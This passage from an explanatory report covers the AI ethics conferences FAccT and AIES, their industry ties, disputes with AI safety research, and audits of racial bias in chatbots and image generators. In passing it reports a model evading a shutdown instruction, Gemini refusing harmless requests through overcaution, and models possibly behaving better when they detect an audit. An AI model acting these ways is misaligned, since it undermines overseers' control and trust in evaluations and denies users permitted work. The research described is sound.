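Meta had returned as a FAccT sponsor by 2025. That year's sponsors also included Amazon, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and TikTok, according to ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025). The AIES (2026) website lists Google as a gold sponsor of the Malmö meeting and IBM as a silver sponsor. AIES's *Sponsorship Opportunities* page prices those levels at $20,000 and $10,000. Gold sponsors at AIES get a table to promote themselves, while FAccT's policy discourages sponsors from holding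 events to recruit staff or promote a brand.

### Company employees on the committees

A company's employees can have more say over the programme than its sponsorship department. In their review, Barocas and Hildebrandt found that 18 of the 72 members of FAccT's steering committee in 2023 had ties to companies that often act as sponsors, seven of them to Microsoft. Barocas, who works at Microsoft Research, was one of the seven, and the review describes him as "himself conflicted". It recommended limiting each organisation to two committee members and barring members from voting on sponsors who employ or fund them.

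According to FAccT's website, two of the four programme chairs for 2025 worked at Microsoft Research and Google DeepMind, and both companies sponsored the conference that year. For 2026, FAccT lists 125 area chairs, who recommend decisions on papers. Twenty-three of them (18%) listed a technology company as their employer, including eight from Google and four from Microsoft.

That is a substantial presence, but these people do not necessarily share their employers' interests. The area chairs also include Mitchell, who now works at the AI company Hugging Face, and Wilson and his critic Krafft. FAccT still accepts papers that criticise companies. "Big AI's Regulatory Capture", a 2026 paper, came from researchers at AIAL, an AI accountability group in Dublin. Another 2026 paper, which MCML summarises, reports on a workshop and an online poll in which participants debated how FAccT should govern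 itself and sent the results to its leaders. This debate is close to the open disagreement Young and colleagues had asked for.

### Who writes the papers

If company money did not put race on the agenda, the researchers' own lives may partly explain why it is there. Sweeney and Buolamwini, both Black women, have described how their research grew out of their own experiences, Sweeney's with an advert about arrest records and Buolamwini's with face-analysis software. Their accounts are more direct evidence of influence than a list of sponsors, although they come from only two people.

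Black researchers were scarce in AI when the two conferences began. Gebru counted about half a dozen Black people among the thousands at the main machine-learning conference in 2016, and the next year she founded Black in AI with the computer scientist Rediet Abebe. The group holds workshops, helps people apply to graduate school and supports those who need money or visas to attend conferences. Gebru was on FAccT's executive committee by 2019, and Abebe was on its steering committee by 2023. Black in AI probably increased the number of people who could write for FAccT and AIES, but its members work on all kinds of AI, so its growth doesn't measure growth in research on race.

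In a 2021 AIES paper, Daniel Acuna and Lizhen Liang compared authors at FAccT and AIES with those at other computer science conferences. They found that Black authors were about as well represented as elsewhere in computer science and that white authors were more common. Studies this large usually have to guess race from names, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that conferences can publish a lot about race without having unusually diverse authors.

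The researchers may be less varied politically. In Laufer and colleagues' small survey, 67% of the 54 people who gave their political views chose liberal, and none chose conservative or libertarian.

Some authors now include a positionality statement, a short passage describing their background and how their identity and experience might affect the work. The practice comes from the social sciences. Laufer and colleagues, for example, disclosed that all five of them were left of centre and that they had started out convinced that FAccT needed a wider range of politics and topics. This helps readers judge which conclusions the team might have been too ready to accept.

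FAccT's programme chairs recommended positionality statements in 2024, and many more authors wrote them. Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas (2025), in *Disclosure without Engagement*, read every such statement in FAccT papers from 2018 to 2024. Some were thoughtful, but they also found a pattern of authors naming parts of their identity without discussing how these affected the research. Schroeder and colleagues worried that readers would fill the gap with stereotypes. For example, a reader who learns only that an author is Black or white might guess at that person's opinions about policing.

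They also found a notable lack of reflection on how working for a company might affect the research. An author can disclose their race and gender in a statement without explaining how their employer reviews papers before publication. At Google in 2020, that review determined whose names could appear on "Stochastic Parrots".

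## Did the focus on bias crowd out other questions?

Two sets of critics think the conferences have focused too much on bias, for almost unrelated reasons. Some researchers inside the field argue that comparing a system's results across demographic groups misses much of what can be wrong with it. People worried about catastrophic risks, such as a loss of human control over AI, think the conferences neglected the most serious danger. Both sets of critics assume that work on bias displaced other work.

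### Five traps

Selbst, boyd, Friedler and colleagues (2019) made the best-known criticism from inside the field in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, presented at FAT* in Atlanta a year after Friedler co-chaired the conference's first programme. They objected to how researchers used abstraction, which means treating part of a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. Programmers could hardly work without abstraction, but a researcher who reduces a court to a table of defendants, scores and arrests leaves out the judges, lawyers and police who largely determine whether the court is fair.

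Selbst and colleagues named five traps that this habit leads to. The table illustrates them, mostly with cases from earlier sections.

| Trap | The mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out part of the system that produces the outcome | Researchers test a risk score for fairness but ignore how judges use it. |
| Portability | Moving a tool to a setting it does not suit | Wisconsin judges saw COMPAS scores at sentencing, a use its designer had not intended. |
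| Formalism | Taking a formula for the whole meaning of fairness | A bank equalises approval rates, but rejected applicants still can't learn why or appeal. |
| Ripple effect | Overlooking how people change their behaviour in response | Women in India borrow in male relatives' names because they expect a credit model to be biased. |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the answer must be technology | A court buys software to predict who will miss a hearing, when reminders and bus fares might get people there. |

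A simple example illustrates the framing trap. Suppose a risk score flags 40 of 100 Black defendants and 40 of 100 white defendants, with equal error rates for both groups. Judges then jail 36 of the Black defendants and 28 of the white defendants, all of them flagged, and release the rest. A researcher who tested only the score would miss this disparity.

Selbst and colleagues advised designers to work through the traps in reverse, starting with whether the problem needs technology at all. They did not want researchers to stop measuring. Their advice is good but slow to follow. Anyone with a public dataset can compare error rates in an afternoon, whereas learning how judges use a score might take months in a courthouse.

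### Fixing bias as a diversion

In December 2018 the legal scholar Julia Powles and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published an essay, *The Seductive Diversion of "Solving" Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. They accepted that biased systems do harm, but argued that treating bias as an engineering problem hides its social causes, and that solving that problem can make matters worse. For example, face recognition that works equally well on everyone is also a better tool for watching Black neighbourhoods.

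Powles and Nissenbaum worried mainly that researchers and companies discussing how to make a system fair tended not to ask whether anyone should build it, or whether companies should own the data behind it. They also thought this suited the companies, a charge the previous section examined.

The essay makes an argument but does not measure what bias research displaced. Part of it has held up well. IBM did respond to criticism of its face software by gathering a million more faces without the users' consent. But the later history of face recognition counts against the essay, because campaigners used the error rates from *Gender Shades* and its follow-up to argue that police should not have the technology at all. In that case, research on bias made it easier to ask whether anyone should use the system.

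### Does the system work?

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar, Selbst and colleagues, 2022), presented at FAccT, argued that researchers, journalists and regulators too often asked whether AI products were fair without first asking whether they worked. Its opening example was a man who went bankrupt after Michigan's software falsely accused him of unemployment fraud, one of more than 20,000 such cases.

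They sorted failures into four kinds:

- Nobody could do the task, such as telling from a face whether someone is a criminal.
- Engineers designed or built the system badly.
- The system breaks down in use, for example when conditions change or someone attacks it.
- The seller exaggerates or invents what the product can do.

A fairness test can miss all four. For example, a hiring tool that tossed a coin for each applicant would be useless, but its selection rates and error rates would be equal across racial groups. It would recommend about half of each group and wrongly reject about half of the good candidates in each.

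Asking first whether a product works also has a legal advantage. Consumer protection and product liability law already cover goods that don't do what the seller promised, so a regulator can act without first deciding what fairness means.

Raji, Kumar and colleagues were writing about systems from 2022 and earlier. The best AI models have since become far more capable, so a general suspicion that AI does not work is out of date, although a particular fraud detector or hiring tool can still fail. Asking whether a system works also can't replace asking whether it is biased. IBM's gender classifier failed far more often on darker-skinned women than on anyone else, so how well it worked depended on a person's skin tone and gender.

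### The case for measuring

Defenders of measurement can point out that several companies corrected their face-analysis software after researchers measured its errors, and that the maker of the health algorithm worked with researchers on a less biased version.

Numbers are also particularly useful in law. An American who brings a disparate impact claim usually starts with statistics that show a gap between groups, and the 80% rule that regulators apply to hiring compares two rates. A regulator can also ask a company to repeat a test and report the result. An essay on the injustice of an institution is harder for a judge or regulator to use, even if it is right about more things.

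Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2020) made a more modest defence at FAT* in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*. They agreed that technical work can't cure deep social problems, but described four ways it can still help: it can diagnose a problem by measuring it, force people to state their goals precisely, show that a promised technical solution is impossible, or make an old injustice newly visible. The study of the health algorithm is an example of the first. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues is an example of the third, because it refutes the promise of a risk score that is fair by every definition.

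Two of the three critiques above appeared at the conferences themselves, so the conferences did not shut these critics out. For its 2020 meeting, ACM FAT* introduced a separate programme called CRAFT ("Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency") and invited panels, debates and art exhibitions. Critics had a less certain route into the main programme that year, because FAT* declared survey and position papers out of scope and suggested that their authors propose tutorials.

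Organisers later became more welcoming to critical work. In its call for the 2021 meeting, FAccT (2020) invited "critical approaches that investigate core assumptions", and by 2024 it had made "critical studies" one of its six areas. However, *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) describes a 2025 poll in which one participant wrote that FAccT was more likely to reject papers that criticise earlier published work. Nobody outside the committee can check this claim without figures on rejected papers.

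### Two fields that rarely meet

Another complaint is that a field calling itself AI ethics should have made catastrophic risk central, because a disaster caused by AI could kill people of every race, including those whom fairness researchers want to protect. Preventing one may also require years of work before the danger is obvious. The complaint applies more to FAccT than to AIES, which opened its first meeting with a panel on superintelligence.

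Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES with 1,780 papers on AI safety to see how far apart the two kinds of research are. Because no peer-reviewed conference is devoted to AI safety alone, they started with an existing collection of peer-reviewed safety papers and added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints (papers released before peer review).

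A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. One was for engagement, meaning how seriously the paper deals with the other field's positions. The other was for integration, meaning how far it combines the concerns of both fields. A score of 3 or 4 counted as high. The two scores together put each paper in one of four groups:

| Engagement | Integration | Name of the group | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
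|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Disengagement | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Low | High | Compartmentalised coexistence | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| High | Low | Radical confrontation | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| High | High | Critical bridging | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Across both fields, 95.4% of papers were disengaged from the other. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers did mention the other field, but usually in passing.

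Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to deal with the other side, but their scores show only that the discussion is absent, not that anyone refused it. Someone studying how well software guesses race from surnames has no particular reason to discuss whether a future system might resist being switched off. It is also hard to tell whether 95.4% is unusual without knowing how often papers in other neighbouring fields, such as privacy and fairness, deal seriously with each other's arguments.

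Outright rejection of the other side was more than four times as common in ethics papers as in safety papers, but this comparison involves only 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's examples include the argument by Raji and her colleagues that fears of losing control assume abilities that systems in use often lack, and the claim that talk of future extinction hides harm AI is already doing.

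Their check on the language model's scores was careful but not fully independent. They read all 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three small groups, plus 100 randomly chosen disengaged papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where their scores differed from the model's, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if persuaded. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but by then the human judges had seen the model's answers.

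The sample of 100 could also have missed a low rate of error. If the model had misclassified even 2% of the disengaged papers, about 67 of them would belong in the other groups, which contain only 163 papers in total. Disengagement would still be by far the largest group, but the comparison between 1.48% and 0.34% is much less reliable.

The two fields also use different vocabularies. Words for racial disparity, injustice and face recognition appear almost only in the ethics papers, while words for catastrophic risk and "backdoor" attacks, which plant hidden behaviour in a model, appear almost only in the safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed any discussion of race confined to a safety paper's main text. A word can also distinguish the fields while being fairly rare in both, so this finding is compatible with the low counts of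 papers about race in an earlier section.

Their evidence supports the charge that FAccT and AIES mostly left catastrophic risk to others, and it also shows that others took it up. The two collections are similar in size, but this is weak evidence of the fields' relative size, because one is a complete set of proceedings and the other depends on where the researchers looked. Still, the 1,780 papers show that safety researchers could publish without these two conferences.

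The fields do overlap on value alignment. About a third of the confrontational papers and a quarter of the bridging papers dealt with how systems learn what people want, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones. Critics asked whether anyone can combine many people's conflicting values into a single target for a machine. Safety measures can also create the kind of problem that fairness researchers study, and fully understanding such cases takes both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote earlier work which found that methods for reducing toxic language had biased a model's predictions against marginalised groups.

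### The quarrel of 2023

The hostility between the fields was easier to see in open letters than in papers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had helped fund the first AIES, called on laboratories to pause the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in its first footnote, and its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had backed Buolamwini against Amazon four years earlier.

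Gebru, Bender and their two other named co-authors did not welcome the letter's citation of their paper. They replied on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as labelling text and images made by AI, but criticised it for dwelling on an imagined future while companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, took their side a few days later in *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023), which called for regulation based on people's rights and opposed more industry self-regulation.

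At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two weeks later, during FAccT's meeting in Chicago, the conference's executive committee and members published a "Statement on AI Harms and Policy". VentureBeat reported more than 150 signatories, including two former White House advisers. Over 250 people have now signed.

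The statement on FAccT's website does not mention extinction, a pause or either of the other letters. Its examples of harm are inaccurate or biased algorithms that deny people life-saving health care, and language models that worsen manipulation and misinformation. Its signatories say they have long anticipated harm from AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", and ask policymakers to use the tools researchers have already developed.

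The signatories seem to come from both sides of the dispute. Buolamwini, Gebru and all four people who wrote *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* signed, as did safety researchers such as Andrew Critch, David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy. Krueger had also signed the statement on extinction. These safety researchers were a small minority of the signatories, but they evidently thought they could support action on present harms without abandoning their own concerns.

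In a statement to US senators, Janet Haven, the head of Data & Society, accepted that an AI catastrophe was a risk but argued that lawmakers should focus on problems affecting Americans now. She wrote that when governments acted on nuclear weapons, they had clear evidence of what the weapons do to people, but that there was no equivalent evidence that AI's threat to human existence deserved lawmakers' "undivided attention".

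Her comparison has a weakness. The clearest evidence about nuclear weapons came from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and a government that waits for similar evidence about AI will act only after a catastrophe. Also, few people ask lawmakers to focus only on that risk. Her argument about what to do first is stronger, because legislators can already describe a discriminatory hiring tool well enough to regulate it.

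### What the scope rules allow

FAccT's calls for papers show how its organisers responded as AI safety became more prominent.

| Meeting | AI safety among the topics | Excludes "purely hypothetical concerns" |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No | No |
| 2024 | No | No |
| 2025 | "Technical approaches to AI safety" | Yes |
| 2026 | "Sociotechnical approaches to AI safety" | Yes |
| 2027 | "Sociotechnical approaches to AI safety" | Yes |

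Both lines appeared in FAccT's 2025 call but not in its 2023 or 2024 calls, so FAccT invited safety researchers and restricted what they could submit at the same time. The programme chairs announced the call in October 2024. They explained the longer list of topics as part of a "big tent" vision (FAccT, 2024) but gave no reason for the exclusion. The timing would fit a reaction to the 2023 quarrel, though nothing in the announcement confirms it.

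In FAccT's 2026 call, new chairs changed "technical" to "sociotechnical", a word for work that studies machines together with the people and institutions around them. They also added safety to the list of things an evaluation might test. The current call, for the June 2027 conference, keeps both changes.

"Sociotechnical" can cover many kinds of research. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* includes tools to reduce polarisation and ways to keep AI systems from manipulating people. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left this kind of work out of their comparison because they found it unclear what the term means in practice.

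The ban on hypothetical concerns probably excludes less than it seems to. An experiment in which a current model evades an instruction to shut down is not hypothetical, and FAccT also invites foresight studies and "threat models", which set out how things could go wrong. A paper on how an imaginary superintelligence would reason is more likely to be excluded. The same rule also excludes work without "deep engagement" with the social side of computing, which may keep out more safety research than the ban on hypothetical concerns does. Many safety papers examine the internal workings of a model and never mention its users, so they would be out of scope even though they are not hypothetical.

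That half of the rule applies to fairness research too. A new formula for equalising error rates, tested on COMPAS with no discussion of courts, could fail it just as easily. In principle, the rule also addresses the complaint that Selbst and colleagues made in 2019. FAccT's account of the 2026 reviews does not give the number of papers rejected as out of scope, so how strictly reviewers enforce the rule is unknown.

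FAccT had published research on the risks of advanced AI before it listed the topic. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), presented at the 2023 meeting, discussed systems that pursue goals, plan ahead and act without detailed instructions or a person in between. Chan and colleagues wanted researchers to anticipate the harm such systems could do rather than wait for it to happen. Chan also signed the 2023 statement.

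AIES is more open to this work. Its 2026 topics include "Control, alignment, and scalable oversight of AI systems" and safety in agents and robots, alongside fairness and bias. Scalable oversight means ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too extensive or difficult to check directly. But AIES "especially" encourages papers that deal with real deployments and institutions, so its organisers share FAccT's preference, though less strongly.

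FAccT's members have shown little sign of wanting a different balance. Participants in the 2025 poll wrote the statements themselves, and none of the 59 that Dudy and colleagues analysed mentions AI safety or catastrophic risk. None mentions race or bias either, and most are about the conference's access, funding, location and format. The 128 voters chose to take part and were about 6.5% of the members of FAccT's main Slack channel. People who stay away because they dislike the scope rules probably didn't vote.

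A conference may also reasonably specialise and leave other topics out. Most of those who voted on the idea agreed that FAccT must remain a leading venue for research on computing and social justice because no other conference has that focus. This defence is weaker if governments treat FAccT and AIES as a guide to every risk from AI, because their omissions would then matter more.

### Is attention scarce?

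Everyone in these disputes assumes that attention is limited. Powles and Nissenbaum thought work on bias distracted from corporate power, Gebru and her colleagues thought talk of extinction distracted from exploitation, and safety researchers worry that the focus on bias distracts from extinction. Whether any of them is right depends on which resource is scarce.

FAccT accepted more papers than in earlier years as submissions grew by 21% between 2025 and 2026, so space on the programme has not been fixed. Race-focused papers also did not push other subjects out, since Silva and Oduro found that such papers made up a steady share of AI ethics research from 2020 to 2025.

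Reviewers are harder to find. FAccT needed nearly 2,800 reviews in 2026, an average of 4.4 per reviewer, and its chairs complained that the pool had not kept up with submissions. A hundred more papers on catastrophic risk would need 300 more reviews, or about 68 more reviewers at that rate, some with expertise that FAccT may lack. But the same number of papers on bias would need as many reviewers, so the shortage limits growth in general.

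Some direct evidence on public attention comes from three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, stressed its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

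This is good evidence against one version of the distraction argument, but it does not test the opposite version, in which reports of bias reduce concern about catastrophe. Surveys of worry also don't measure how legislators spend their time or foundations spend their money, and an hour or a dollar spent on one problem is unavailable for another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding, but thought it might be one of the main causes of the hostility between the fields.

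Researchers' time is also limited, but not every researcher would have worked on every question. Buolamwini came to face analysis through her own experience, and there is no reason to think she would otherwise have worked on how to control a superintelligence. Crowding out is more plausible between questions that the same people could have studied. A computer scientist who spent a year closing the gap in COMPAS error rates might well have spent it finding out what judges do with the scores, or whether a county needed them. Critics inside the field therefore have a stronger case than those outside it that work on bias displaced research they wanted, though nobody has measured how much.

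## How is racial bias studied in language models and image generators?

Auditors can't test a chatbot for racial bias the way ProPublica tested COMPAS, by comparing each defendant's score with whether they were later arrested again. The same chatbot may write a cover letter, explain a rash and plan a holiday, so there is no single decision whose error rates auditors can compare between Black and white people. Most replies also have no recorded outcome to check them against, and users rarely state their race.

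Researchers test models for racial bias with inputs they create themselves. They send a model pairs of prompts that differ only in a sign of race, such as a name or a dialect. They also repeat a neutral prompt many times and count how often each racial group appears in the results, or ask questions about racial groups and score the answers. Swapping names is the oldest of these methods. Long before today's chatbots, economists sent employers matching résumés under different names, and Sweeney searched for names on Google.

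### Swapping names

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, AIES 2024) tested three language models that turn a text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so software can compare a job description with résumés and shortlist the closest matches.

The researchers used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They added first names associated with Black men, Black women, white men or white women to the résumés, always with the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans. They then shortlisted the 10% of résumés closest to each job description. The compared groups had equal shares of the pool, so a model that ignored names would have shortlisted them equally. The table shows how often a statistical test found a clear preference.

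| Comparison | First group preferred | Second group preferred |
|---|---|---|
| White names and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% |
| Men and women | 51.9% | 11.1% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% |
| White names and Black names, equally common | 22.2% | 51.9% |

The 85.1% figure is the share of tests that showed a preference for white names, not a white applicant's chance of being selected over a Black one. A shortlist of 10,000 résumés with 5,200 white names and 4,800 Black ones would count as a preference for white names, and so would a shortlist with 9,000 white names.

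The reversal with equally common names is a bigger complication. For their main tests, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to match the US population. The models may have been responding partly to how familiar a name was. A tool that favours familiar names could still disadvantage Black applicants, which would be disparate impact. But familiarity can't explain why Black women did better than Black men, because their names were about equally common.

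Later researchers asked chatbots to make hiring decisions themselves. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told 14 models to act as a hiring manager and decide whether a candidate should get a phone interview. They used 6,006 real American job adverts and 24,024 pairs of invented candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. It accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.1% of the total. A field experiment with 108 large American employers had found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in the same direction.

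Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and four had no clear gap. The largest gap was in a small Llama model that Meta released in July 2024, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that companies trained models to stop favouring white names, overcorrected, and then came closer to neutral. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and their evidence about 2023 comes from a single model.

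In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found even less bias in newer models. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of their 36 planned comparisons by race and gender showed a clear gap after they corrected for the number of comparisons. To check that their method could detect bias, they planted a gap of 0.50 places in some rankings and measured 0.48. They could not reliably detect planted gaps of 0.10 or less, so they could have missed small biases.

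Some audits also include résumés without names, to help separate the effect of race from the effect of having any name at all. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that one Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate's résumé lower when it had a Black, Hispanic or white name than when it had none. An auditor who compared only the Black-named and nameless versions would have wrongly attributed the lower score to race.

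Employers can't solve the problem just by deleting names from résumés. A literature review in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence from nine models that a résumé's wording can still reveal the applicant's demographic identity.

### Comparing dialects

How people write can also signal their race. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested this with African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. *Nature* published the study that August.

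Hofmann and colleagues adapted a method from linguistics, in which researchers play recordings in different dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. They used tweets in African American English and in standard American English. One might begin "I be so happy" and the other "I am so happy". They put each tweet into an unfinished sentence about the kind of person who would say it, then measured how likely 12 versions of five language models were to continue with each adjective on a list. Some tweets were exact translations of each other, while others were unrelated.

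A simple score for a word is the logarithm of a ratio, averaged over many tweets:

score = log(probability after African American English ÷ probability after standard English)

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after one tweet and 1% after its translation, the ratio is 2 and the score is about 0.69. A score of zero means that dialect makes no difference.

GPT-4's top five adjectives for speakers of African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with people's ratings of its answers, described Black people much more favourably than its predecessor GPT-3, but its associations with the dialect were about as negative. An audit that only asked models to describe Black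 people would have missed these negative associations with the dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues also gave models hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. For first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. These results show that dialect alone can change a model's decision, but they can't be used to predict wrongful convictions, because no court would decide a murder case from a tweet.

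The models in that study are now several generations old. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, a 2026 FAccT paper by Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, tested three models from 2024 on the same translated tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When they rated tweets separately, they rated the standard English versions more favourably on almost every trait, though many of the gaps were small. When they rated both versions side by side, the gaps mostly grew, by an average of 52% in DeepSeek-V3. This matters for recruitment, where a model may compare candidates directly.

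The gaps were among the largest for articulateness, incoherence and lack of sophistication. A rater could mark informal writing down on those traits without thinking less of the writer, so lower ratings for intelligence are better evidence of prejudice. Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often widened the gaps, and presented this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. But Hofmann and colleagues had named Black people rather than the dialect, and a model could have learned to speak well of Black people and still mark down the dialect.

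One possible cause of racial bias in chatbots is the reward model, the software that scores a chatbot's answers during training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often scored African American English lower than mainstream English with the same meaning. They were also about 4% less accurate at predicting which answers people would prefer when the text was in African American English. A chatbot trained to earn high scores could learn the same preference for mainstream English.

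The problem extends beyond American dialects. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) included Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin in a test of judgements about housing, and found bias related to a dialect's prestige as well as to race.

### Counting who appears in images

An image generator has to give people an appearance even when the user asks only for "a software developer". Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), which they presented at FAccT in 2023.

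Generated people have no racial identity, so the researchers needed a rule for labelling them. They took photos of real people who had stated their race and used CLIP, a component of Stable Diffusion, to turn each photo into a list of numbers. They averaged the lists within each race to get one reference point each for white, Black and Asian faces, then gave each generated face the label of the nearest point. The method is rough and has no Hispanic or mixed-race category.

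By this measure, 99% of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States. The generator also reversed a real difference between cooks and chefs. American cooks are more likely to be white than American chefs, who earn nearly twice as much, but most of the generated cooks were not white and most of the generated chefs were.

Changing the prompt did not always prevent stereotypes. When Bianchi and colleagues requested "a white poor person", most of the images still showed people with darker skin, sometimes with blue eyes. OpenAI's DALL·E, which had safeguards against stereotypes, showed people with a range of skin tones in different jobs, but its images showed an African man with a more worn-down house than an American man.

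Researchers also have to decide what racial mix generated images should show. The American workforce is a convenient standard, but many users live elsewhere. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares images from three models with US population data by place, occupation and surname, without declaring any mix fair. The results varied considerably between models and between these three kinds of prompt.

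*Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) applied the same counting method to text, comparing the characters that language models wrote for 41 occupations with American labour statistics. Hispanic and Asian workers appeared more often than in the statistics, and white workers less often. The lower share of white workers did not lead to a higher share of Black workers, who were also underrepresented, by about nine percentage points. A gap of that size would cut their share of an occupation from 12% to 3%.

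### Gemini's historical images

Google's chatbot Gemini became the best-known case of overcorrection. In February 2024, Google let it create images of people. Users soon found that it drew racially diverse Vikings and Wehrmacht soldiers, and female popes, according to *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025). Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that the images often played down or left out white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February, about three weeks after the launch.

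The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Raghavan said Google tuned Gemini this way because its users come from around the world and might not want every picture of football players to show one ethnicity. He didn't mention research on bias, so his account isn't evidence that work at FAccT or AIES influenced the tuning, though Google was addressing a problem that Bianchi and colleagues had measured.

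Accuracy and diversity can conflict within a single historical request. If everyone who signed a document was a white man, a picture that shows women or people of other races signing it is wrong. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tested instructions to diversify images and found that they made historical scenes less accurate. Giving the system facts about who had taken part improved its accuracy about which racial groups were present by more than 22%. A generator that can distinguish general requests from historical ones can therefore show a range of football players and still depict history correctly.

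*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) gave neutral prompts to Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Software classified more than 96% of the people in the 3,200 images as white, so Gemini's mistakes did not mean that image generators in general had begun to leave out white people.

### Questions about groups

Standard sets of questions are cheaper than experiments with names or images, and a developer can run them on every new model. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) uses three of them:

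- BBQ checks whether a model relies on stereotypes instead of facts. A question might describe a Black man and a white man outside a bank and ask which one was planning a robbery. If the story does not say, the right answer is that nobody can tell.
- Discrim-Eval asks for decisions about imaginary people whose demographic details vary.
- The Difference-Awareness benchmark includes cases where treating groups differently is the right answer, which is the distinction that Gemini's image generator failed to make.

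*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) applied the last of these to ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, using questions on subjects such as affirmative action and cultural appropriation. People disagree about both, so a model's score depends partly on whether its answers match the views of whoever wrote the answer key.

*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation* argues that developers should pay less attention to such scores and more to how models behave in discussion, for example whether they keep their position when others disagree. A model that gives a fair answer and then abandons it under mild pressure would pass a written test but could still mislead a user.

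### Do the tests predict behaviour in use?

Earlier audits had reached opposite conclusions about racial bias, sometimes for the same model. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, suspected that the question format caused the disagreement, and gave 14 models 600 invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants on average. When they ranked several appeals together, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 places below white claimants on average, and Black claimants level with white claimants.

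Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the appeals differed only in the claimants' names, most models gave everyone the same amount almost every time. When the appeals also described different situations, which made the test less obvious, the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. One explanation is that the models had detected an audit and behaved better than usual. In that case, the standard test with identical applications would make models look fairer than they are.

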